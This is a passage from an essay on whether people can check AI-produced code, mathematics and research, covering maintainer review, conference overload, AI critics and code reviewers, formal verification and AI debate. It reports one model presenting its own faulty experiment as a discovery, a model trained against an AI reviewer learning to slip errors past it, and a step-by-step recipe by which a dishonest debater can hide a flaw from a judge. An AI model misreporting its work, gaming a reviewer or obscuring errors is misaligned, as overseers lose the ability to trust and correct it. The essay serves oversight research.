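One limit is reviewers' knowledge of the project. Some changes solved the problem but broke other code, and others were of poor quality because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. A competent programmer from elsewhere might not notice either fault. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. If that continues, more of the remaining faults will be ones that only people close to the project can recognize.

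The other explanation is that nobody had written down what the maintainers wanted. They rejected about 15 of the 47 human-written changes that their own projects had once merged. The artificial set-up probably caused some of this, since the problems were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. But they rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the disagreements seem to have been about finishing touches. A clearer style guide might settle those disagreements, but another week of reading wouldn't.

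Unstated standards and unfamiliar code help explain why models write changes that maintainers reject, but these explanations are compatible with a shortage of time. The maintainers could still tell which changes to reject, and a busy project doesn't have enough of their hours. Coding is therefore still paired with a shortage of time, though, as in Chen and Stratton's data, the scarce hours belong to people who know the project.

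Newer models may need less correction. METR gave each model one attempt with no feedback, and expects better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. FrontierCode tests models on difficult coding tasks and requires their code to meet production standards. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest set in June 2026, against 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. That is fast progress, but more than two thirds of those tasks remained unsolved.

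### Mathematics when a program can check the proof

Mathematicians have a much stronger test than programmers do. In a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Reviewers then need much less expertise to decide whether the result is correct, because they can rely on the proof being valid even if they can't follow it. Programmers can use the same technique to prove some properties of software.

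People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author claims. Suppose a theorem covers every network with properties A and B, but no network has both. The program will accept any claim the theorem makes about those networks, because there are no counterexamples, but the result is worthless. A mathematician who knows the area also has to decide whether a result is interesting and what follows from it, though this usually takes much less time than checking a long proof line by line.

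Reviewers have more papers than they can discuss, even though correctness has become easier to establish. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) changed its rules for 2027 because of AI. STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where most results are theorems. Its organisers explain in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. They also give figures for several conferences, and STOC's latest total is in its public list of submissions.

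| Conference | Field | Earlier submissions | 2027 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOC | Theoretical computer science | about 800 in 2025 and in 2026 | 1,665 |
| SODA | Algorithms | not given | 50% more than in 2026 |
| ITCS | Theoretical computer science | not given | 66% more than in 2026 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 12,000 in 2025, 20,000 in 2026 | 60,000 |

The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without any limits. They received 1,665 despite limiting each author to five.

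STOC's programme committee has 99 members. If three of them read each paper, the load rises from about 24 papers per member to about 50. Members have 13 weeks between the submission deadline of 2 November 2026 and the promised decision date of 1 February 2027, so each would go from reading just under two papers a week to almost four. They can pass papers to outside reviewers, but most of those presumably come from the same community, which hasn't doubled in size.

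By the test in the first section, this is a shortage of time. A specialist given another week could usually reach a sound verdict on one more paper, but specialists don't have enough time between them to review 1,665 papers. Time therefore seems to have run out before expertise in this part of science, contrary to the forecast for science as a whole.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has the same problem. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. In November, Times Higher Education reported that they had risen again in October, to 42,152. The rise doesn't prove that the cap failed, because submissions might have risen more without it. STOC had also told authors to submit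 every paper to arXiv before its November deadline, which could account for some of the 1,789 extra papers.

Arguably, the underlying shortage is of understanding, and the queue is longer because fewer authors understand what they submit. Writing a proof used to require understanding it, so at least one person had thought hard about every paper before it reached the committee. The organisers write that theoretical computer scientists also used to hold back papers that fell short of STOC's standard, which authors from outside the field may not know. If authors stop doing this work, reviewers have to do it.

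The new rules partly reflect this. Each submission needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the result, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This saves reviewers time, since watching a video is quicker than checking a long proof. But the talk is only a proxy for the quality of the result. An author could clearly explain a proof that contains a subtle error, and reviewers might reject a correct and important result because its author speaks poorly. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and watching all 1,665 once would take around 700 hours.

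Still, the videos test whether authors understand their papers, and they aren't evidence that reviewers can't understand them. Better evidence for an expertise limit would be specialists with plenty of time and a machine-checked proof who still couldn't explain why the result was true or how to use it. STOC's explanation doesn't suggest that this is common yet.

The number of submissions is also an imperfect measure of the extra work. The public list doesn't separate papers that AI wrote from the rest, and a reviewer can reject a plainly weak paper in minutes, while one that looks as though it might be important takes longer. Conferences may also be short of suitable reviewers. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, has a new rule for 2027 that limits each author to one paper with no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a reviewer usually needs to have had a paper accepted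 before. CVPR evidently wants people who add to the reviewing load to bring someone qualified to share it.

### Open-ended research that experts can still grade

Much research has no proof to check and no single number to improve. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on this kind of work by giving them its own employees' tasks, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. Staff listed the requirements that a good employee's work would meet, then marked each model's output against them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

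In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

The graders could explain what was wrong. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. Epoch's staff recognised that the set-up was faulty, but a reader who didn't know how such experiments work might have believed the claim.

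Other open-ended tests have had similar results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) added tasks that require judgement to METR's usual tests. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff judged none of the designs useful.

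Experts in coding, mathematics and research still know enough to check models' answers, but checking them takes a lot of work. Hong and colleagues found that grading real tasks takes more work than running most standard benchmarks, and they note that a person must still find and fix every mistake in an answer that scores 65% before anyone can use it. A RAND report on using models as graders also lists the cost of human grading as a common bottleneck in testing models on open-ended tasks.

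A three-day AI safety competition in September 2026 gives a rough idea of how much time human review takes. It drew 234 entries, and the organisers told judges to allow 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback. At that rate, reading every entry once would take one person 78 to 117 hours, or two to three working weeks. That is manageable for a competition, but a company whose models produce 234 reports a day would need about ten to fifteen full-time judges.

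One of the judges had enough time but did not keep a consistent standard. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes reading seven reports in one long evening and the eighth the next day. Schipper then checked the scores with a script and found that the standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. This is one person's account of eight reports, but fatigue or habit could cause the same drift in anyone who grades AI work all day. Extra hours would help if judges used them to rest or to mark reports twice, but not if they used them to mark more reports.

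The experts succeeded at grading work that mostly fell short, and a misread experiment or a cluttered chart is easier to spot than a subtle mistake in an otherwise excellent study. As models approach the employee standard, the remaining errors will probably be harder to find. Epoch has already stopped testing one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. A reader can still catch an occasional bad chart at a glance but can't check a research conclusion that way.

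Some graders can also compare an AI's work with a human's version of the same job, which is easier than judging the work alone. They won't have this advantage with new research, because nobody will have done the job already. In the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI agents on freelance projects, evaluators compare each result with one that a paid professional produced. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test was released.

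Machine-learning research with a numerical goal avoids much of this. In a test called InnovationEval, models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They subtitled their summary "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Running the technique shows how well it works, so nobody needs to take the model's word for it or be a great expert, and the main cost of checking is computing.

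### Choosing between research plans

A research plan is harder to judge than finished research because the results don't exist yet. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

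With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's 60% is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. In Hong's November results, models also preferred their own output to better human work. A laboratory that let a model choose between research plans to save its experts' time would have little reason to trust the choices.

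The human figure is more relevant to the forecast. People agreed with the labels on 77% of the pairs, but the labels are themselves opinions, so this figure measures agreement rather than accuracy.

More time might reduce the disagreement, because a reader could find a flaw in one of the plans. A specialist in the exact topic might also do better. But for many pairs, the only way to find out which plan is better would be to carry out both projects and wait. Funders rarely pay for both, so, like a company that takes strategic advice, they rarely see how the alternative would have turned out. For this part of science, a lack of feedback from outcomes is at least as plausible a limit as a lack of expertise.

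None of these tests covers laboratory science, where the forecast may be more accurate. *SFBench* found that experts in the physical sciences can be too specialised to judge claims even within their own sub-field, and no program can check a claim about a new alloy the way Lean checks a proof. But experiments are slow, so laboratory science could also run short of outcomes first. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 experiments and a laboratory can run 20 a year. If the scientists run only the 20 that look best, they learn nothing about the other 980. They could instead run their top 15 and five picked at random from the rest. Comparing the two groups would slowly show whether their choices beat chance, but the random picks would take up a quarter of the year's experiments.

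### Dividing science by how people confirm results

The forecast's main mistake seems to be treating science as a single domain. Scientists confirm results in very different ways, and the shortage reviewers face first appears to depend on which of those ways is available.

| Kind of work | How people find out whether it is right | Shortage that the evidence points to |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | By reading the proof, or having a program check it | Specialists' time |
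| Machine learning with a numerical goal | By running the method | Computing, more than human judgement |
| Open-ended analysis | By having experts read it | Experts' time, and a consistent standard |
| Research plans | By carrying out the project, often over years | Probably outcomes, with expertise a close rival |
| Laboratory science | By experiment, over weeks or years | Unknown; expertise and outcomes are both plausible |

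None of the measured kinds of work clearly fits the expertise pairing yet. But this evidence, like the data on code review, is limited because flaws that no reviewer knew enough to notice are hard to count.

For anyone choosing research now, the division matters more than the label "science". Tools that help specialists read faster suit mathematics and open-ended analysis about as well as code, whereas a funder comparing research plans might learn more from methods meant for strategic advice. Debate and expert help are still useful where reviewers can't follow the work, but the case for them depends mostly on what models will produce next and on parts of science that nobody has measured.

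## Whether AI reviewers save human time without letting errors through

An AI reviewer can save a specialist time by pointing out likely flaws in a piece of work. If it finds none, the specialist may skip reviewing the work altogether, which saves far more time but lets through any error the AI missed. Most of the evidence comes from code, where companies already use these tools every day.

### How to train a critic

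Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an early AI critic at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People summarised particular aspects of stories and articles, pointed out flaws in summaries, and judged whether other criticisms were fair, and the researchers trained language models to imitate them. People looking for flaws found about 50% more with a model's help. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries that someone had written to mislead.

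The method assumes that checking a criticism is easier than coming up with it. A programmer may need an hour to find a bug but only a minute to confirm it once somebody points to the line. If this is true, people can train a critic by judging its criticisms, even if they would have missed many of the flaws themselves.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could explain what was wrong. They found no clear sign that the explanations were catching up as models got larger. So an AI critic may recognise a bad answer and still give the human reviewer nothing useful to check.

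McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code written by ChatGPT. They trained a critic called CriticGPT with RLHF:

1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into the code and describes it as if they had found it in a review. They also try the bug on an existing critic, which should miss it at least one time in three.
2. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered code. They rate whether each one caught the planted bug, whether it invented problems and how helpful it was overall.
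3. The researchers train a reward model on the overall ratings and use it to train the critic.
4. When the critic is in use, a search program generates many possible critiques. It chooses one by adding the reward model's score to an adjustable bonus for each passage criticised.

The planted bug gives contractors something specific to look for. They agreed with each other less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

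Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes, and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the humans' shortfall mostly to shorter reviews, then to missing knowledge, such as how a particular library works, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. That order fits the view that attention limits code reviewers before expertise does, though reviewers who spent 50 minutes on a short piece of code weren't very short of time.

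The more problems an AI critic listed, the more likely it was to catch the real bug, but also to invent problems or complain about trivia. CriticGPT invented problems more often than people did. Contractors who started from its draft and deleted the comments they disagreed with wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and included fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did. This is good evidence that critics improve reviews, but not that they save time, because a person still reviewed every piece of code.

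CriticGPT also criticised answers that ChatGPT's trainers had marked as flawless. When contractors reviewed those answers again with the critiques, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second contractors who worked without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours CriticGPT because it had chosen which answers were reviewed again, but much of a critic's purpose is to direct people to the answers that need another look.

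### What companies measure once a reviewer is in use

CriticGPT reviewed only short pieces of code. The later OpenAI reviewer that Trębacz describes can search a whole project and run the code. With those abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

OpenAI deliberately let this reviewer miss some problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz gives a formula for when a comment is worth showing:

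value of a comment = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

For example, a comment about a typo in somebody's private notebook may be definitely correct and still not be worth a minute of their attention. The formula covers only comments the tool might make, so it can't measure the harm from faults the tool never detects.

Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This acceptance rate is easy to collect, but it differs from *precision*, the share of comments that are correct. Developers can ignore a correct comment because they are busy, or follow a wrong one because it sounds sensible. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a developer described people who introduced new problems by changing their code after superficially plausible AI comments.

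Trębacz also reports that fewer merged changes needed bug fixes later. This is a more direct measure of whether errors get through, but the post gives no figure, and the models writing the code were also improving, which could explain some of the drop.

### What people would miss if they read only flagged changes

Suppose a team has 100 changes to review, 10 of them faulty, and each takes half an hour to read, so reading them all takes 50 hours. A tool that flags 80% of the faulty changes and 20% of the sound ones would flag 8 faulty changes and 18 sound ones. Reading only those 26 takes 13 hours and saves 37, but the other two faulty changes are accepted unread.

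The table compares this with a more sensitive tool and a more cautious one. All the rates are invented.

| Tool | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Hours of reading | Faulty changes nobody reads | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50 | 0 | – |
| Sensitive | 95% | 50% | 27 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 13 | 2 | 31% |
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | 5 | 5 | 53% |

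The cautious tool's flags are correct about as often as authors at OpenAI act on comments. But a tool that flagged 90% of the faulty changes and 9% of the sound ones would also be correct in 53% of its flags, and it would leave one faulty change unread instead of five. So even if the acceptance rate measured precision perfectly, readers could infer very little from it about how many faults a tool misses.

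People miss faults too. If reviewers read everything and catch 70% of the faults, three of the ten get through. With the middle tool, they would catch 70% of the eight flagged faults and let 4.4 through in total. But a good critique also shows them where to look. If it raised their catch rate to 95%, only 2.4 faults would get through. A team could therefore read about a quarter as much code and let fewer faults through, provided the critiques raised its catch rate on the flagged changes from 70% to more than 87.5%.

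This gets harder as code improves. If two changes in 100 were faulty, the middle tool would flag about 21, and roughly twelve of every thirteen of those would be false alarms. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong will probably start reading flagged changes less carefully.

### Why developers with AI reviewers still struggle to keep up

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy reviewing loads. They also surveyed 2,590 developers there in July and August 2026. Among those asked, 78% thought AI had made their reviews better and 4% worse, while 68% thought it had made them faster and 11% slower.

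Even so, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before people wrote code with AI, and only 22% found it easier. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much developers used or encountered AI review, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Developers who had personally used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

The tools may save time even if their users report more difficulty than non-users. Newman and colleagues suspect that developers turn to AI because they are overloaded. Suppose busy developers have 20 hours of reviewing a week, others have eight, and only the busy ones use a tool that cuts their reviewing time by a quarter. The users would save five hours a week, but they would still have 15 hours of reviewing and would report more difficulty than the non-users.

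The tool might also save time on each change while colleagues use their own AI tools to submit more changes. Reviewers would then work faster but still fall further behind, which fits both sets of answers and the longer queues found in other studies. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also had few people to compare with, since 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing and only 1% had no experience of it.

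The survey gives some reason to worry that errors get through. Among those asked, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. On another question, 46% said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Developers suggested remedies for most of the main problems with AI review, such as giving the tool project-specific instructions, but suggested none for relying on it too much.

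We can't tell from these answers how many faults got through, because developers know about a missed fault only if somebody finds it. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved its intended problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after the change had gone in.

### Checking before submission and ranking by risk

The remedy that developers in the survey rated most helpful was for authors to check their code, alone or with an AI tool, before asking a colleague to review it. The author should know what the change is for and can fix simple mistakes before they take up anyone else's time. Checking may also force authors to understand code that an AI agent wrote for them. In the survey, 49% said authors had become more likely to be unable to explain a change, while 26% said less likely.

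When authors check their changes before submitting them, some of the work moves from reviewers to authors, so a company should count both groups' hours. Early checking can also make a later AI review look more reassuring than it is, because a clean report adds almost no evidence if the author has already run the same tool and fixed everything it flagged. The human reviewer still has to look for errors the tool tends to miss.

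Ranking changes by risk saves time more directly, because people can leave the safest ones to automatic checks. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes a system at Meta called RADAR that does this for selected changes of low to medium risk. It combines AI review with other automatic checks and sends riskier changes to people. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. These changes had to be undone about a third as often as others and caused production incidents about a fiftieth as often. The median time to finish a change fell by roughly 70%.

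The time saved is impressive, but the safety figures are less convincing because RADAR handles changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. Its incident rate should be lower even if its reviews are no better than a person's. To measure the effect of the review itself, Meta could send a random share of the eligible changes to people and compare the results.

People learn about a codebase by reviewing it, and Houck reports that the RADAR team recognised the loss of this learning as another drawback of automatic review. If fewer engineers get to know each part of a system, the reviewing hours a company saves now could leave it with fewer capable reviewers later. Newman and colleagues add that pointing people to particular parts of a change may make them worse at noticing faults elsewhere.

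### Proving that software cannot crash

Formal verification uses machine-checked proofs to show that code has a given property, so people don't have to trust a reviewer's judgement about it. Writing such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

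The project started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, but can try only some of the possible inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks and produced proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

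A reader could easily take "proved" to mean more than this. The proofs leave out:

- **Wrong answers.** A library that calculates the wrong total and exits normally can satisfy the proof.
- **Other ways into the library.** Each proof covers a particular test program, and other software may call functions that the test never uses.
- **Other conditions.** The proofs assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux on RISC-V chips. Larger inputs or mistakes in that model could still cause trouble.

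The x86 instruction set is much more common in real deployments than RISC-V, but harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two organisations believe is the first published proof covering a complete program of this kind on x86 Linux. The proof applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. It covers only one program, but it suggests that the choice of chip won't be a lasting obstacle.

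Proving that code does what its users want is harder, because somebody has to specify what they want. For example, a function that should return the largest number in a list could always return zero and still pass, if the specification requires only that the result is zero or more. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a high verification rate can mean little.

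Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But about 95% of the accepted programs included no formal statement of what their result should be, and only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separate specification. The method had never required such statements, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people measure verification, not the method. In their own system, which requires a link to a specification, 11% of verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15% on another. On the second benchmark, the system produced a fully successful program in only about 8% of attempts.

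Formal verification saves the most time when a short specification covers a lot of code. The specification "does not crash" takes a minute to read and applies to every library, but a full specification of a payroll system might take as long to review as its code.

### When the same model writes and reviews the code

OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model doing different tasks. If the writer is wrong about how a library works, the reviewer may be wrong in the same way and approve the mistake. The worked example doesn't account for this, because it assumes the tool misses errors at random, in which case running another tool might catch them.

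A model can catch some of its own errors because finding a fault may take only one well-chosen test, while writing a change means searching through many possible solutions. Trębacz found that even a reviewer using a small fraction of the writer's computation caught a large share of the serious problems that earlier reviews had identified.

Trębacz also compared the reviewer's performance on code from Codex and code from people. Authors acted on 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written changes. The reviewer also found a larger share of the problems that people had already confirmed in human code than in Codex's code. Its performance fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation.

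Trębacz considers the reviewer similarly effective on code written by Codex and by people. Mild shared blind spots could explain the differences, but there are other possible causes. Codex may work on different tasks from people, its bugs may be harder for any reviewer to find, and authors may treat comments on AI-written code differently.

A more serious problem is that these comparisons leave out the faults that matter most, which are those that the writer, the reviewer and every person missed. The test with known problems contains only faults that people had already identified, and CriticGPT's tests contain only bugs that people had planted or already caught. A reviewer could therefore score well on such tests and still have a large blind spot that nobody has noticed.

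Suppose the middle tool in the example catches 80% of the bugs planted to test it. Among ten natural bugs, however, three come from misunderstandings it shares with the writer, and it catches none of those. It would catch 80% of the other seven, so it would miss 4.4 of the ten, whereas its test score suggests it would miss 2. Running it again might catch some of the other missed bugs, but not those three.

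Outside code, the overlap between AI reviewers in the study of *Nature* papers suggests that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would.

Training could make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for getting code past an AI reviewer may learn to make the mistakes the reviewer overlooks. Trębacz writes that OpenAI watches for this but has no clean way to measure it directly. A proof checker is harder to fool because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But if one model writes both the code and the specification, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

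### A trial that would settle the question

None of these studies compares human hours and missed faults on changes assigned at random. A large software company could do so by randomly assigning teams to one of three rules for a few months:

- People review every change without AI help.
- People review every change with an AI critique.
- People review only the changes that the AI flags.

The company should assign whole teams to each rule, because time saved on one change goes into reviewing others. It should count all human time, including the time authors spend checking and the time anyone later spends on repairs. Independent experts would then examine a random sample of merged changes from each group without knowing which rule the team had followed. The sample has to include changes that the AI passed and nobody read, since missed faults would be there.

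Telling a 20% miss rate from a 30% one, with the usual 5% significance and 80% power, takes about 290 faults per group. If one change in ten is faulty, the experts would have to examine about 2,900 changes per group, and more if faults cluster within teams. That is a lot of work, but feasible for a company with thousands of developers. Planting known faults and removing them before release would reduce it, though planted faults can't fully replace natural ones.

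The trial could also test for shared blind spots. Two models from different developers would each write code and then review both their own code and the other's. If each model missed more of the faults in its own code than the other model did, companies would have good reason to buy the models that write and review their code from different developers. If both models missed the faults in one model's code equally often, switching between these two reviewers wouldn't help, because those faults would either be harder to find or lie in a blind spot the models share.

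## Whether debate and expert help let people judge science they cannot check

Someone still has to decide whether an AI critic is right. A programmer can often find out by running the code, but a manager reading about a new battery material may be unable to tell a fatal objection from a pedantic one. In a debate, the other side answers the objection and the critic replies, which should eventually narrow the disagreement to something the manager can check.

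### A game that should favour the truth

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so each side benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

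Suppose one system claims that a new coating doubles a battery's life. Its opponent objects that the coated batteries may have lasted longer because the laboratory kept them cooler. The first system replies that the test log lists 25°C for every battery. The opponent answers that the temperature readings for the coated batteries stop after 100 of the 800 charging cycles. A judge who knows no chemistry can open the log and check this. If the opponent is right, the coating might still work, but this test doesn't show that it does.

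A lie should be harder to defend than the truth because a false conclusion needs a false step somewhere. The honest side only has to find that step, and the liar then has to defend it with further claims. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument. If each round halves the number of steps in dispute, 20 rounds narrow about a million steps to one.

Irving and colleagues compared debate with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing they need. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to problems in the class NP, where a short proof is enough to confirm an answer. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can correctly judge any problem in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class. In a small experiment, two agents tried to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to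 88.9%.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In many experiments, the researchers assign the consultant an answer that is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. This makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, since a real AI adviser would normally choose its own answer and be right more often.

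### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can narrow a million steps down to the false one only if the honest debater knows where to look. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that dishonest debaters could often make long arguments that both sides knew were wrong but in which neither could find the error. Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*.

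The clearest example comes from arithmetic. A quick test can show that a very large number has factors without finding any of them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number, and there is no known fast way to do that.

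A judge might learn to distrust that particular trick. The arguments about physics were harder to spot, and Barnes and Christiano thought people could build them for every physics question they had been studying. Their recipe is roughly this:

1. Pick a relevant claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
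3. Defend that claim in the same way, and keep going.

After enough rounds of debate, a liar is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost any claim. The liar doesn't need to know which assumptions are false, so questioning the liar won't identify them.

Honest arguments can look the same to the judge as dishonest ones. Both can run to dozens of steps, and an error in any of several could invalidate the argument. In one case, one side says the argument is very probably sound, and the other says it must contain a mistake. Checking steps at random rarely settles the dispute. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 50 has a 5% chance of finding it.

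This matters for science because experts often know things for reasons they can't explain step by step. A chemist who has seen hundreds of similar reactions fail may be rightly 90% sure that a new one won't work. To convince an outsider, the chemist has to make a different and much longer argument, and may be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it.

### Making the liar find the flaw

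Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed who has to do the searching. A *prover* splits a claim into parts, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. That part becomes the next claim to split, and a person judges the last one. If the prover calls an estimate too low, then:

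prover's reward = truth of the part (1 or 0) − estimated probability

The sign is reversed if the prover calls the estimate too high, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that the whole claim is false and that each part has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because one wrong part makes the whole claim false. If the prover picks a part at random and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The prover can't find the flaw either, so obfuscation no longer gives it an advantage.

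A prover that knew which part was wrong could exploit the error. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can give probabilities that the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth.

The proof relies on three main assumptions. The human judgement at the end has to be right. For true claims, some AI system of the kind in training must be able to answer every question that comes up along the way. The prover must also be able to find a *stable* argument, one that doesn't collapse because of small doubts about its parts. An argument has stability ρ if

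chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × chance that any one part is wrong

even when the errors fall in the worst possible pattern. Smaller values of ρ are better. A chain of ten steps that all have to hold has a ρ of 10, so a 2% chance of error in each step could mean a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such delicate arguments with the question of whether most studies of a drug found that it works. If 40 out of 60 did, ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. This gives a ρ of 4, so a 2% chance of error in each study would mean at most an 8% chance of error in the conclusion.

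The protocol therefore suits science that rests on many independent results better than science that rests on one decisive experiment or a long derivation. If the prover has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. That is the safer mistake for overseers, but it could make them miss the most original discoveries, which often start with thin evidence. Shared assumptions are also a problem, because somebody has to raise them as separate claims. The ten papers on scheming, for example, all relied on one theory.

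A prover could split a claim into a few parts at a time, but not into 60 studies at once, because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false parts. In the published bound, each extra part multiplies the estimator's computation by about eight.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed. Although the formal argument was fairly short, finding the error took specialists. Beth Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

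### People judging debates about science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary debates on 507 people. The debates covered ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in living things. Participants chose between two statements and said how confident they were. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Others questioned a single consultant instead.

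| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the second, fourth and fifth rows were statistically significant. The improvement in the third row, where participants read about one question and then answered another on the same topic, could easily be due to chance.

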